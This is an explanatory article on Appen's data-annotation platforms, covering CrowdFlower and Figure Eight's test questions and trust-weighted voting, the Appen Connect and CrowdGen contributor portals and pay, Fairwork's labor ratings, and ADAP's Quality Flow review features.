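# Appen's annotation platforms: Appen Connect, the Figure Eight platform and ADAP

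## CrowdFlower and Figure Eight, 2007 to 2019: jobs, test questions and trust scores

Data labeling, or annotation, means attaching answers to raw data. For example, a person marks a tweet as positive or negative, or draws a box around each pedestrian in a photograph. Machine learning systems learn from these answers, and developers also use them to test finished systems. Fairwork (2025), a research project that assesses working conditions, describes Appen, an Australian company, as a supplier of human-annotated datasets for AI and machine learning and notes its reputation as an industry leader.

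An annotation business needs two pieces of software. One is a contributor portal, where people sign up, qualify for projects and collect their pay. Appen calls these people contributors, and most are independent contractors. The other is a job platform, where customers load data, design questions and check the answers. Appen's portal today is CrowdGen, and its job platform is the Appen Data Annotation Platform (ADAP), as Appen's *Glossary* calls it. ADAP began outside Appen, at a San Francisco startup that was using the platform's main method of checking people's work by 2010.

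### From Dolores Labs to Figure Eight

Lukas Biewald and Chris Van Pelt founded Dolores Labs in 2007. They saw a need for temporary workers to do simple tasks that nobody could automate, and experimented with such tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. One experiment, a site named Facestat, collected 20 million assessments of people's faces within three months. The founders thought the name Dolores Labs sounded too much like research, so they renamed the company CrowdFlower and officially launched it in 2009. It became Figure Eight in 2018, and Appen bought it in March 2019.

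CrowdFlower found its contributors through other companies' websites, which it called channels. Vakharia and Lease (2013) counted more than 100 channel partners in *Beyond AMT*, a comparison of seven crowd work platforms. Customers who ran their own jobs on the basic plan could use about 70 of them, and customers on the "Pro" and enterprise plans could use them all. Some contributors were paid in an online game's currency. Mechanical Turk was a channel until about 2014. CrowdFlower then dropped it because it was slower and less accurate than the other channels, according to Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, a study that used the platform.

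This arrangement gave CrowdFlower access to a very large workforce, but the company knew very little about the workers and could identify only those who had opened an optional CrowdFlower account. Some rivals vetted people before giving them work. CloudFactory, for example, put applicants through a Skype interview and an online exam. CrowdFlower instead assessed people while they worked. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing*, a survey of the field by Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues (2018), explains that customers cannot take the answers on trust because they come from people "with unknown or varied skills and motivations".

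### One job from upload to launch

The routine for running a job stayed the same through both changes of name. Fürnkranz and his coauthors ran their job before the company became Figure Eight, and they describe the same sequence of quiz, paid work and removal that Appen's help articles now teach customers. One example is the job about American Airlines in *Quality Management*, Appen's lesson for new customers.

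The customer starts by uploading a table of tweets. Each row, one tweet, is a unit. Next comes the form that contributors will fill in. This one asks for the author's feeling toward the airline, then whether the tweet mentions an airport code, then for the code itself. Customers build forms in Custom Markup Language, or CML (originally CrowdFlower Markup Language), a set of tags that look like HTML. The second question might read:

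```
<cml:radios label="Is there an airport code?" validates="required">
  <cml:radio label="Yes" />
  <cml:radio label="No" />
</cml:radios>
```

Appen's *cml:radios* documents the outer tag, which draws a group of buttons. Each inner tag adds one choice. Few customers need to type the tags by hand because a graphical editor writes most of them, according to Appen's *Guide to CML Custom Markup Language*. Vakharia and Lease cite an early comparison by Finin and colleagues, who labeled names in Twitter posts on both CrowdFlower and Mechanical Turk and considered Mechanical Turk's use of standard HTML and JavaScript an advantage over CrowdFlower's private language.

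The customer next writes test questions, a built-in CrowdFlower feature that the same comparison valued. A test question is a unit whose correct answer the customer already knows; researchers call such units gold data. In the uploaded table, it is a row with TRUE in a column named "_golden", plus the correct answer and a reason for each question on the form. A contributor who answers it wrongly sees the correct answer and the reason, so test questions also train contributors. Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* recommends reasons in full sentences that refer to the instructions and explain why the wrong answers are wrong. Test questions should look exactly like the other units, or people will take more care over them.

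Appen advises 50 to 100 test questions per job. The number limits how much each contributor can label, because a contributor sees each test question only once and normally has to stop after seeing them all. By default, according to Appen's *Guide To: Test Question Settings*, the quiz is as long as a page, and each later page contains one test question. In a job with 50 test questions and ten rows per page, the quiz therefore uses ten test questions. The other 40 allow 40 pages with nine ordinary units each, so a contributor can label at most 360 units.

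When a form has several questions, a contributor who gets one field of a test question wrong gets the whole test question wrong. If errors are independent, someone who is right 90% of the time on each of three fields will pass only about 73% of these test questions (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Appen therefore suggests that customers with long forms fill in the correct answer for only some fields, and vary which ones, because the software ignores any field without a correct answer filled in.

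The customer then set the minimum accuracy and the number of judgments to collect for each unit, and could restrict the job by country and contributor level. A judgment was one contributor's complete set of answers for one unit. CrowdFlower sorted contributors into three levels by their accuracy on earlier jobs, and those at higher levels could take more jobs, some of them better paid. It described Level 2 contributors as people who had answered over a hundred test questions across many types of job with "an extremely high overall Accuracy". It also awarded badges for particular skills and ran an optional leaderboard.

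### Quiz, work and removal

Once the job is live, a contributor reads the instructions and enters quiz mode, in which every unit is a test question. Those who reach the minimum accuracy go on to work mode, where they label real units in pages of usually five to ten rows, without knowing which row is the test question. A contributor's trust score for a job is their accuracy on its test questions, and it changes as they answer more of them.

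If the score drops below the minimum, the software removes the contributor. It also marks all of that person's answers in the job as untrusted, including those from before the drop, and leaves them out of the results. Other contributors then label the same units again, so every answer in the customer's final file comes from someone whose score never fell below the minimum. The rule is harsh on contributors, because one missed test question late in a job can void several hundred judgments that nobody has looked at individually.

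### Combining the answers

Several contributors have now labeled each unit, and they will not always agree. The software picks the answer with the highest confidence score, which is a vote weighted by trust. If contributor *i* has trust score $t_i$, the confidence in an answer *a* is

$$\text{confidence}(a)=\frac{\sum_{i\,\text{answering}\,a} t_i}{\sum_{\text{all}\,i} t_i}$$

Appen's *How to Calculate a Confidence Score* gives an example with eight responses and three possible answers: beef, chicken and veggie. The trust scores of the people who chose each answer add up to 4.4703 for beef, 1.8571 for chicken and 0.9231 for veggie, or 7.2505 in total. Dividing each sum by the total gives confidence scores of 0.6166 for beef, 0.2561 for chicken and 0.1273 for veggie. Beef, with the highest score, goes into the results.

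Weighting by trust barely changed beef's score. No trust score can exceed 1, so at least five people chose beef, at least two chose chicken and at least one chose veggie. Those minimums already add up to eight, so a plain count gives beef 5/8, or 0.625, almost the same as the weighted score. Weighting will often make little difference, and the removal rule matters more, because it has already excluded everyone with a low trust score. With a minimum of 70%, the remaining weights range only from 0.7 to 1. Three contributors at 0.7 still outvote two with perfect scores, by 2.1 to 2.0. Four at 0.7 lose to three with perfect scores, by 2.8 to 3.0, so trust decides ties and some narrow votes in larger groups.

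The software also uses the plain count to calculate a score called agreement. Appen's *How to Calculate Overall Unit Agreement* defines a unit's score as the average, across its questions, of the share of respondents who gave the most common answer. If three of four contributors agree on one question and two of four on another, the unit scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.63. Newer jobs can stop collecting judgments on a unit once agreement is high enough, according to Appen's *Guide to: Dynamic Judgments in Quality Flow*.

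Jobs without test questions have no trust scores, but they can use "worker agreement with aggregate", or Wawa, which is the share of a contributor's answers that match the combined answer. In the example in Appen's *Calculating Worker Agreement with Aggregate (Wawa)*, a contributor who matches on four of six units scores 67%. Wawa saves the work of writing gold data, but it measures contributors against their own group's answers, so when most of them make the same mistake, a contributor who avoids it gets a low score.

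### How much a quiz can tell

Trust scores rest on small samples, and at the start of a job the sample is only the quiz. Take a quiz of ten questions with a pass mark of 70%, and a contributor who answers each question correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of passing is the chance of seven or more correct answers:

$$P(\text{pass})=\sum_{k=7}^{10}\binom{10}{k}p^k(1-p)^{10-k}$$

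Someone who flips a coin on two-choice questions has *p* = 0.5 and passes about 17% of the time, or roughly one try in six. A contributor who is right 70% of the time passes about 65% of the time, so the quiz shuts out a third of the people who meet the customer's standard exactly. One who is right 90% of the time passes about 99% of the time. Other lengths give different odds:

| Questions in quiz | Correct answers needed | Coin-flipper passes | 70% contributor passes | 90% contributor passes |
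|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 19% | 53% | 92% |
| 10 | 7 | 17% | 65% | 99% |
| 20 | 14 | 6% | 61% | over 99% |

Five questions, the default length for a job with five rows to a page, is a poor choice. Seventy percent of five is 3.5, so the real pass mark is four out of five. About one good contributor in twelve fails, and nearly a fifth of the coin-flippers pass. With 20 questions, only 6% of the coin-flippers pass and almost no good contributors fail. Quiz length makes little difference for a contributor whose true accuracy is 70%, exactly the pass mark. A longer quiz also reduces how much work each contributor can do. In the job with 50 test questions above, going from ten quiz questions to 20 lowers each contributor's ceiling from 360 units to 270. Adding answer choices, where the task allows it, screens out guessers without lowering that ceiling. With four choices, a pure guesser passes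 the ten-question quiz about 0.35% of the time.

Work mode catches many of the guessers who pass the quiz. If quiz and work answers count toward one running score, a guesser who passed with seven out of ten and then misses the first test question in work mode drops to seven out of eleven, or 64%, and is removed from the job.

### The mix of correct answers

If 84% of the test questions have the same correct answer, a contributor who notices this can give that answer every time and usually clear a 70% minimum score without reading anything. CrowdFlower studied this problem early. In *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010) took 256 product searches from a large online retailer, with five results for each, and asked people on Mechanical Turk to label every result as "Matching", "Not Matching", "Off Topic" or "Spam". In the data they used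 for scoring, 82.67% of the results were "Not Matching".

The researchers ran five versions of the job at the same time and randomly assigned 255 workers to them. The versions looked identical and differed only in the share of test questions whose answer was "Not Matching", which ranged from 8% to 84%. Each worker first had to get through 20 training items, then received five test questions for every 20 items, with an explanation after each mistake. The researchers collected five trusted judgments per result and took a majority vote.

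The vote was most accurate, at 87.67%, in the version whose test questions had the most even mix of answers (about 45% "Matching" and 47% "Not Matching"). It was 85% accurate in the version whose test questions mirrored the real data. Labeling everything "Not Matching" would have scored 82.67%, five points below the best version. Individual workers scored below that baseline in every version, but they did best when the test questions mirrored the data, averaging 79% against about 75% with the even mix. A plausible explanation is that skewed test questions taught everyone to favor the common answer, which raised individual averages but led workers to make the same errors, which a vote cannot cancel.

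The groups were small, with 17 to 37 people passing the training in each, and the paper reports no significance test. Three of its four authors, including Biewald, worked at CrowdFlower. Appen still advises customers to write about as many test questions with the answer "Yes" as with "No".

Good test questions take time to write. In *Programmatic Gold* (2011), Oleson and colleagues at CrowdFlower proposed generating them with software. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021), which reviews this research, reports that the method raised the proportion of test questions without raising costs.

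### Opinions, disputes and shared answers

Outside researchers used these ready-made controls in their own studies. Fürnkranz and colleagues tested whether people find short rules more convincing than long ones, where a rule is a statement such as "if the mushroom has a white veil and a silky stalk, it is poisonous". They showed contributors pairs of machine-learned rules and asked which was more plausible, on a five-step scale. They admitted only Level 2 contributors from the United States, Britain and Canada, set the quiz threshold at 70%, removed anyone who finished a page in under 180 seconds, and paid 7 cents per judgment. This left 2,958 trusted judgments from 390 people, who showed no general preference for the shorter rules.

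*SUBJQA* (Bjerva, Bhutani and colleagues, 2020) used the platform after Appen bought it to build a dataset of more than 10,000 questions about customer reviews. Contributors earned 5 cents per annotation for marking the answer in each review and rating how subjective the question and answer were. They saw five questions at a time, one of which an expert had already labeled, and were removed if their accuracy on the labeled questions fell below 70%. Despite these checks, when the researchers inspected 100 of the answerable questions by hand, they found that 11% had noisy or incorrect answers.

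Test questions are least reliable when a job asks for opinions, as both projects did. The software compares a contributor's answer with the job owner's. In the airline job, the "correct" feeling of a tweet is whatever rating the person who wrote the lesson gave it. A contributor who reads tweets differently loses trust, and is eventually removed from the job, for disagreeing with one person. Those who remain will tend to agree with each other, so a high confidence score can partly reflect how the job owner selected them. Le and colleagues had already warned that agreement can come from a shared cultural bias, an ambiguous question or collusion, as well as from a correct label.

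Appen lets contributors contest a test question and give a reason. The customer sees what share of people missed the question and what share contested it, and can then change the answer or switch the question off. According to Appen's *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow*, which describes the current version, trust scores then update, and people who were disqualified because of the question can return to work. A customer can also accept several answers from the start, for instance both "Slightly Positive" and "Highly Positive". If too many people miss and contest the questions, the software pauses the job and emails the customer. The instructions for SubjQA told contributors to contest a test question if they thought their own answer was valid.

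This corrects mistakes and ambiguous items well enough, but it handles real differences of opinion less well because the customer decides every dispute. Fürnkranz and his coauthors avoided this problem with test questions that showed the same rule twice, changing only the order of its conditions, so the only defensible answer was to have no preference. Such questions check whether people are reading without judging their opinions. The method only works where the task allows a comparison with a known result.

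Contributors can also share answers with one another. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* summarizes earlier research that found workers learn to recognize and flag gold questions when a job repeats a small pool of them. CrowdFlower had a countermeasure by 2013, when Vakharia and Lease listed "Hidden Gold" among its features. In the current version, a customer can hide the answer to any test question, so contributors never learn it was a test.

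Hiding test questions weakens the other remedy. A contributor who does not see the correct answer learns nothing from a mistake, and one who does not know that a unit was a test has no reason to contest it. If the stored answer to a hidden question is wrong, the customer has to notice that too high a percentage of people missed it.

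## Appen Connect and CrowdGen, 2019 to 2026: recruiting, qualifying and paying contributors

Appen recruited its own contributors through its portal, Appen Connect, whereas CrowdFlower got its workers through other websites. In 2019 Appen bought Figure Eight's job platform for its contributors to work on.

### The purchase of Figure Eight

Appen (2019) told the Australian stock exchange on March 11 that it would pay US$175 million upfront, or 5.7 times Figure Eight's 2018 revenue, to buy the company. It would pay up to US$125 million more in March 2020, depending on how much Figure Eight's subscription revenue grew during 2019, and expected this second payment to be US$60–80 million.

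Figure Eight brought Appen its job platform and annotation tools, about 107 employees, and nearly 200 customers on annual subscriptions, few of whom already bought from Appen. Contributors made 325 million judgments on the platform in 2018. Appen already had more than a million contractors, who together spoke over 180 languages. It planned to manage them through Appen Connect and give them work through Figure Eight's software.

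Appen's purchase of Figure Eight closed on April 2, 2019. Appen (2019) announced on April 18 that Figure Eight's customers could now send jobs to Appen's crowd directly from the Figure Eight platform.

Figure Eight kept its name for another year. In April 2020, Appen closed the Figure Eight website and moved the platform, developer portal and help center to the Appen name (Appen, 2020). Appen was using the present name, ADAP, by July 30 of that year, when it told contributors about a data leak. Barlew (2022) also used it in *Figure Eight Federal and Appen Capabilities*, a January 2022 presentation to IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Appen's partner in that presentation, Figure Eight Federal, kept the old name.

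### From application to invoice on Appen Connect

Appen's recruiting text for Appen Connect described surveys that took less than an hour and projects that lasted for months or longer. Contributors had no set hours, and many projects required a qualification exam. This exam was separate from the quiz at the start of a single job on ADAP. Passing it admitted a person to a whole project, which might not use ADAP at all.

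Fairwork (2025), in its May ratings of 16 online work platforms, followed one contributor, a Peruvian social science graduate it calls Alejandra, through the process. She found Appen on LinkedIn. Before she could earn anything, she had to apply, register, open an account with the payment service Payoneer, train, and pass the qualification. She spent six to nine hours a day on Appen from Monday to Friday, including unpaid training and qualification time.

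She did short tasks on a platform owned by one of Appen's customers. She got an alert when tasks were available, but other people had often taken them by the time she reached her computer. She aimed for $10 to $15 a day, or $1.10 to $2.50 an hour, but on some days she made only $1 or $3. Tasks often appeared around six in the evening, just as she finished, so she kept checking her phone and sometimes worked past two in the morning.

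Piecework projects paid contributors a fixed amount per finished item and nothing for time spent waiting. Hourly projects paid for recorded time, and the project team set an expected number of hours per week. Both kinds of work were paid monthly, and contributors could see the invoice on the Appen Connect dashboard.

### What CrowdGen changed

CrowdGen replaced Appen Connect at the beginning of September 2024, according to *Message from Appen CEO Ryan Kolln* (Kolln, 2024). Alejandra remembers the move happening in August. Existing contributors kept their logins but had to set up their payment method again, because Appen had changed its payments provider and could not transfer the old details.

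New applicants now choose a project before they have an account. Those whom Appen shortlists receive an email with a sign-up link, and Appen's *You've been shortlisted. Let's get you in* takes them through the rest:

1. They enter a phone number, choose a password and type in a six-digit code from their email.
2. They give an address and sign three agreements, the first of which is the Master Services Agreement.
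3. They link the account to an authenticator app on their phone, which generates a fresh code for logging in.
4. They reach a dashboard that shows the project they applied for and a button marked "Continue with qualification".

On its page introducing the new portal, Appen asks contributors to fill in their age, gender, location, languages, dialects and skills so that CrowdGen can also recommend projects automatically. By June 2026, Appen was promising in *Where expert contributors shape frontier AI* to match people only with projects in their own field and to tell them the pay rate before they began.

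Appen's *General payments FAQ* defines target hours on the timesheet as the hours the project team expects each week, and committed hours as those the contributor has offered to work. Completed hours are those the contributor reports having worked. On some projects the software tracks activity in the work tool and records the hours or units, while on others the contributor enters them. Contributors cannot edit an entry after submitting it and can only dispute it.

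Contributors dispute errors in their counted hours by the day, and a dispute delays pay only for the days in question. A contributor who worked 20 days and disputes two of them receives pay for the other 18 first, and for the disputed two once Appen has settled the dispute. Contributors contest a reviewer's verdict on the quality of their work separately, in ADAP.

Appen credits each month's earnings by the 14th of the next month, according to its *Choose how you get paid*. Someone who works on June 1 may therefore wait until July 14, a little over six weeks. The money goes into a CrowdGen wallet, and contributors can withdraw it through PayPal, Payoneer, Airtm or, in most places, a local bank. Letting earnings build up before withdrawing them saves on fees, which matters to people who earn a few dollars a day.

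### What a task pays

Appen's *You've been invited to join Project Millettia* advertises a small collection project. Appen wants people aged 46 to 65 in the western United States, whose first language is not English, to record 150 short English sentences. Appen pays $60 and estimates that the work takes two to three hours, which comes to $20 to $30 an hour, or 40 cents a sentence. It pays the full amount on completion, and at least 135 of the recordings must pass a quality review.

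The same page also contains instructions that seem to belong to another project, for a "Social Media Video Evaluator" who earns $300 for completing 750 evaluations. That is again 40 cents each, but with no estimate of the time. The applicant first has to read study guides and pass a qualification, and the only payment on offer is the $300 at the end. The hourly rate depends heavily on how long a video takes. The last column below assumes three unpaid hours of study and testing:

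| Time per video | Hours for 750 videos | Hourly rate | Hourly rate with three unpaid hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 6.25 | $48 | $32.43 |
| 1 minute | 12.5 | $24 | $19.35 |
| 2 minutes | 25 | $12 | $10.71 |
| 3 minutes | 37.5 | $8 | $7.41 |

Appen pays for some qualification time. It promises to pay applicants for the hours they spend on the domain test in *Shape the future of AI with your expertise*, its recruiting page for mathematicians, doctors and other specialists. These specialists can work at any time as long as they meet weekly targets.

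Appen's stated goal is to pay above the minimum wage in every market where it operates, as it tells contributors in Appen's *What you can expect from CrowdGen*. It calls the program Fair Pay, and Appen's *Global Crowd* credits "built-in technology capabilities in our platform" for it, without giving a formula. Any such setting has to turn an hourly wage into a price per judgment, and the basic calculation is simple. For a target wage *w* and an expected time of *t* seconds,

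$$\text{price per judgment}=w\times\frac{t}{3600}$$

With a target of $12 an hour and an expected time, *t*, of 60 seconds, the price is 20 cents. The weak point is *t*, because anyone who takes longer earns less than the target. A careful contributor who needs 90 seconds earns $8 an hour, and if the customer bases *t* on the median contributor's time, half the crowd will fall short.

The formula also leaves out time between tasks. Fairwork (2023) surveyed 250 workers on Appen and four other platforms for small data tasks. They spent an average of 23.5 hours a week on the platforms, including 6.3 unpaid hours, mainly looking for work and taking qualification tests. A contributor with those hours who earns $12 per paid hour would average about $8.80 an hour over the whole week.

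Actual earnings in the survey were far lower, at about $2.15 an hour. The respondents lived in 51 countries with very different living costs, and Fairwork did not try to draw a representative sample, so the figure is a rough guide to pay for this kind of work, not an estimate of Appen's own rates. Appen has published totals instead, including $157 million paid to contributors in 2022. That averages $157 for each of the million people it counts as its crowd, though most of them probably did little or no paid work.

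### Late pay, lost accounts and leaked records

Appen paid some contributors late in the first pay cycle on CrowdGen. Kolln apologized in October 2024 and blamed problems in moving payment data to the new system. Attempts to repair the data then caused some contributors to see wrong amounts on their screens. He said over two-thirds of payments had gone out on time and promised the rest by the end of that week. In its *CrowdGen Payments Update* (2024), dated October 22, Appen told contributors that some had received only part of their money so far and that it would open a separate channel for missing September hours.

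Alejandra was paid two weeks late, and others waited longer. Capital Brief's *Appen says it fixed its payment fiasco* reported that contractors were still chasing their September pay weeks after the faulty migration, although Appen had publicly said the problem was solved.

Appen Connect had its own payment failures. People Matters summarized reporting by Australia's ABC about invoices that came late or went missing for a whole month, including one for hundreds of hours of work. Appen spokesperson Christina Golden acknowledged invoice problems on one project and said the company had already dealt with them.

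In Capital Brief's *'Slap in the face'*, some contractors also accused Appen of cutting pay rates by up to 90%. An unnamed North African translator said their rate had fallen from $24 an hour to $3.

CrowdGen's timesheet disputes do not help contributors who lose access to a project. In September 2024, Alejandra earned $30 in a day, the most her daily limit allowed. The next morning she found her account on the customer's platform deactivated. An automated email listed possible grounds, including working from another country, using a VPN (software that can hide a user's location) and poor quality. She denied breaking any rule and said her quality score was 90% to 95%. Appen replied after two months that it was investigating, but after four months it still had not given her a reason. Because the work took place in the customer's system, she could not look up her quality reports to argue her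 case, and Appen did not answer her request for copies.

Kenyan data labelers have made similar complaints. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Australia*, Appen denies an allegation that it locked a contributor out for talking to investigators, citing login records from about September 13, 2024 into February 2025. These logins are good evidence against a permanent lockout, but they don't rule out a shorter one.

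It is hard to establish whether Appen pays for earlier work when it removes someone for low accuracy. ADAP discards that person's judgments, but this rule concerns data rather than pay. The *General payments FAQ* has no entry on the subject. Fairwork awards a point to platforms that pay on time and for all completed work, and it withheld that point from Appen in both 2023 and 2025. A missing point means that Fairwork lacked proof, so it does not show that Appen leaves the work unpaid.

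WIRED reported in 2023 that minors were joining data-labeling platforms with relatives' details, and interviewed a Kenyan who had joined Appen at 16. He and his friends labeled data after school, often for eight hours or more. Appen declined to comment on the record. CrowdGen has since added an email code and an authenticator app to account setup, but these show only that someone controls an inbox and a phone. A teenager could complete both steps with a parent's help or documents.

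The largest known leak affected the job platform but not Appen Connect accounts. Have I Been Pwned's *Appen Data Breach* (2020) counts almost 5.9 million users whose details were stolen in June 2020 and later sold online. The records held names, email addresses and scrambled passwords, and some also included phone numbers, employers and IP addresses. Appen told the stock exchange that the intruders had come in through an outside provider whose system it was trying out, according to MultiLingual's *Appen (ASX:APX) Targeted By Hackers*. It found no evidence that anyone had taken customers' training data and told investors that the incident was limited and "not material", though contributors whose phone numbers were for sale had more reason to worry.

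### Fairwork's ratings

Appen has never scored above four out of ten in Fairwork's ratings, which award up to two points for each of five principles: pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. A company can earn the second point for a principle only if it has earned the first.

| Published | Workers covered | Score | Points awarded for |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Employees at Imus, Philippines | 4 | Minimum wage; fair treatment; data management and appeals; worker voice |
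| May 2025 | Freelance contributors | 3 | Job availability; health and safety; freedom of association |
| July 2023 | Freelance contributors | 3 | Job availability; health and safety; freedom of association |
| 2022 | Freelance contributors | 3 | Job availability; health and safety; due process |
| 2021 | Freelance contributors | 4 | On-time pay; minimum wage; health and safety; freedom of association |

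The December 2025 score covers a separate group of about 1,400 data workers whom Appen employs in an office. Fairwork surveyed 129 of them and interviewed 14. Their basic pay was about 644 pesos ($11) a day, above the regional minimum of 560, but Fairwork found too little evidence that it amounted to a living wage. More than half of those surveyed worried about living costs most of the time or always.

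Appen employed these workers project by project, with no end date in the contract. When a customer had no work, they went on unpaid "Mandatory Time Off". Managers told Fairwork that this usually lasted no more than a week, but one annotator described going months without pay. Some projects required eight hours of active "tool time" a day, and the software counted workers as idle after two minutes without activity. The same annotator told Fairwork that colleagues clicked each other's mice during toilet breaks to avoid being counted as idle.

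Appen made 15 changes during this assessment. It stopped using the monitoring program Time Doctor, gave content moderators counseling and ten extra days of paid leave a year, and set up a monthly forum for staff. Employees who receive a dismissal notice can now formally appeal within five working days, while Alejandra, as a freelancer, could only file support tickets.

Fairwork's May 2025 ratings gave Appen both points for freelancers' working conditions. Fairwork credited a safety policy, measures to manage the supply of work, and a new program that pays some contributors for training when they cannot find projects. These measures may have limited effect in practice. Alejandra competed for tasks late into the night, and she went two months without income when she needed eye surgery in 2023.

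The evidence for Appen's representation point is also thin. Fairwork awarded it because Appen's modern slavery policy recognized freedom of association, but found no proof that the company bargained with any group of workers. Fairwork gave Appen no points for contracts or management, although it found an anti-discrimination policy.

Appen's Fairwork score for pay has fallen. The oldest entry in Fairwork's *Appen (Cloudwork)*, apparently the 2021 assessment, credits Appen with systems for paying on time and a policy of paying above local minimum wages. Irish Tech News' *Freelance and microwork platform unfair to worker* confirms that Appen was one of only two platforms with such a wage policy in the 2021 ratings. Appen still showed Fairwork a minimum-wage policy in 2023 and 2025, but it could not earn the second point for pay because it had not earned the first. Fairwork revised its criteria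 in 2021 and 2024, so stricter criteria may explain part of the drop.

Appen told Fairwork in the 2025 assessment that it was moving from a separate qualification for every project to one for each level of task difficulty. This would reduce unpaid time, since someone applying for five projects at the same level would take one unpaid test where they might previously have taken five.

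## ADAP and Quality Flow up to 2026: routing, review and worker metrics

Qualification on CrowdGen controls who enters a project. Customers then have to check the work itself on ADAP, and test questions alone are not enough for this.

Test questions suit short, fixed answers such as an airport code, but not transcripts. Two careful people who transcribe the same ten minutes of speech will rarely type identical text, so requiring an exact match with a stored answer would reject good work, and a vote would rarely find matching answers to count. Appen's *Product Release Notes* (2024) for June announced a partial remedy that lets customers accept typed answers that are close enough by Levenshtein distance. This is the number of single characters that must be added, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other. The method allows for typing errors, but it can also accept an answer with the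 opposite meaning, since "can" and "can't" differ by only two characters.

A customer can split a long recording into segments, but a contributor who gets segments at random can't follow the conversation. Quality Flow, a newer project system inside ADAP, can keep the segments together so that one person works through them in order. Appen supports test questions in such projects only as a quiz, not mixed into the paid work, so someone has to review the paid work directly.

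Quality Flow is built around that kind of review. An older feature, described in Appen's *Guide to Workflows*, already let customers chain jobs by passing rows on at random or by confidence score. According to Appen's *Why use Quality Flow?*, Quality Flow adds continuous review of all or some of the data, feedback that contributors may be allowed to answer, and a way to put data through several jobs without downloading and uploading it each time.

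Quality Flow was in use by July 2023, when Appen's *Product Release Notes* (2023) listed several additions to it, including multiple judgments per unit. At first, customers had to ask Appen to turn it on. It had no test questions until June 2024, so until then customers relied on reviewers and repeated judgments.

### One dataset, several jobs

A customer uploads data to the project once, then sends units to jobs. The project's dataset holds the latest result for each unit. Contributors label the units in a work job. To have that work checked, the customer adds a QA job after it, which copies the work job's form and adds rejection options and a feedback box. Depending on the settings, reviewers can correct a judgment or only accept or reject it. Another setting stops people who work in both jobs from reviewing their own judgments.

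A leading QA job draws on the project's whole dataset, and customers use it to review finished work again. In one guide, Appen also recommends it for data labeled elsewhere, but says that a leading QA job automatically takes its annotations from other jobs in the project. For outside labels, Appen tells customers to create a work job and put `task-type="qa"` in the CML.

The customer sets what percentage of each contributor's work goes to a following QA job, and can also set a minimum number of units per person. The minimum matters for people who do little work, since at 10% someone who labels 20 units has only two reviewed. Changing the percentage affects only future submissions, so raising it from 10% to 15% does not send any more of the old work to reviewers, but the customer can select old units and send them manually.

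Customers can learn something about each contributor from a sample, but sampling does little to clean the data. If a contributor labels 200 units and gets ten wrong, reviewers who check 10% of the work will find one error on average, and the other nine will stay in the dataset. There is about a one-in-three chance that the reviewers find no errors.

Customers can also move units from one job to another, either by hand or with a filter that automatically picks out units meeting set conditions. Two switches control what happens to the existing judgments:

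| | Overwrite on | Overwrite off |
|---|---|---|
| **Carry over on** | The next contributor sees the earlier judgment and replaces it | The next contributor sees the earlier judgment and can revise it, and the project keeps the original |
| **Carry over off** | The next contributor starts fresh, and the new judgment replaces the old one | The next contributor starts fresh, and the project keeps both judgments |

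Appen warns that the wrong combination of settings can cause work to be lost. People who see an earlier answer may also go along with it, so only the bottom right combination produces an independent second opinion that can be compared with the first.

### Stopping when contributors agree

A work job can collect between 1 and 200 judgments per unit. Most units need far fewer than 200, and many are so easy that a second or third judgment adds nothing. Appen's *Product Release Notes* (2025) for January announced dynamic judgments in Quality Flow, a feature that stops collecting judgments on a unit once contributors agree. The customer sets the minimum and maximum number of judgments per unit. Appen recommends a minimum of two and a maximum of three to five. These settings lock once the customer starts sending data to the job.

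The simpler stopping rule counts matching answers. In Appen's example, contributors sort animals into categories, and the software stops collecting answers for an animal once two match. Two people answer "mammal" for one animal, so that unit is finished. Another animal gets "mammal" and "other", so a third person sees it and chooses "mammal", which gives the two matching answers needed.

*Dynamic Judgments* (Desthuilliers, 2025) promotes the feature as a way to cut costs while keeping quality high. For a question with two choices, stopping once two answers match gives the same result as a best-of-three vote, since a third answer could not change the outcome. If each contributor is right 80% of the time and errors are independent, both methods give the correct answer 89.6% of the time. The dynamic version needs an average of 2.32 judgments per unit, 23% fewer than the fixed vote of three.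 Compared with a fixed vote of five, which would be right about 94% of the time, it saves more money but is less accurate. Desthuilliers also cites Francis Galton's observation that the median of 800 guesses at an ox's weight was remarkably accurate, which is weak support for a method that may stop after two people.

The other rule uses the confidence score, the trust-weighted vote described earlier. In Appen's example, the threshold is 0.65 and three contributors have trust scores of 100, 100 and 66.67, which total 266.67. For one animal, the two with perfect scores choose "reptile" and the third chooses "amphibian". Confidence in "reptile" is 200/266.67, or 0.75, so the unit is finished.

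For another animal, the two with perfect scores disagree. One chooses "fish", while the other joins the less trusted contributor in choosing "bird". "Bird" has two votes out of three, but its confidence is only 166.67/266.67, or about 0.63, and the software asks for a fourth judgment. If that comes from someone with a trust score of 100, the possible results are:

$$\text{fourth vote for bird: }\frac{266.67}{366.67}\approx0.73\qquad\text{fourth vote for fish: }\frac{200}{366.67}\approx0.55$$

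A vote for "bird" finishes the unit, while a vote for "fish" puts "fish" in the lead but leaves the unit open. A fifth judgment can't then bring the confidence up to the customer's threshold, because even another perfect contributor choosing "fish" would raise its confidence only to 300/466.67, or 0.643. With a maximum of five judgments, the customer gets an answer below that threshold.

The 0.65 threshold also accepts a two-to-one split among three equally trusted contributors, because that split gives a confidence of 0.667. A customer who wants another opinion after every such split needs a threshold above two-thirds.

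Forms with several questions cost more because the software checks each question separately and keeps collecting answers if any question fails. Customers can exclude a question from the check unless it appears only after a particular answer to an earlier question.

### Review, rework and disputes

Votes are little help with a transcript, so the customer needs a reviewer. Reviewers can correct work and send it back, and since May 2025 they have also been able to grade errors, according to Appen's *Product Release Notes- May 2025* (2025). The customer defines error classes and gives each a severity from 0 (nothing wrong) to 1 (very poor work). The reviewer picks one or more classes for a unit, and the software adds up their severities. If the sum reaches the customer's rejection threshold, the software marks the unit as rejected.

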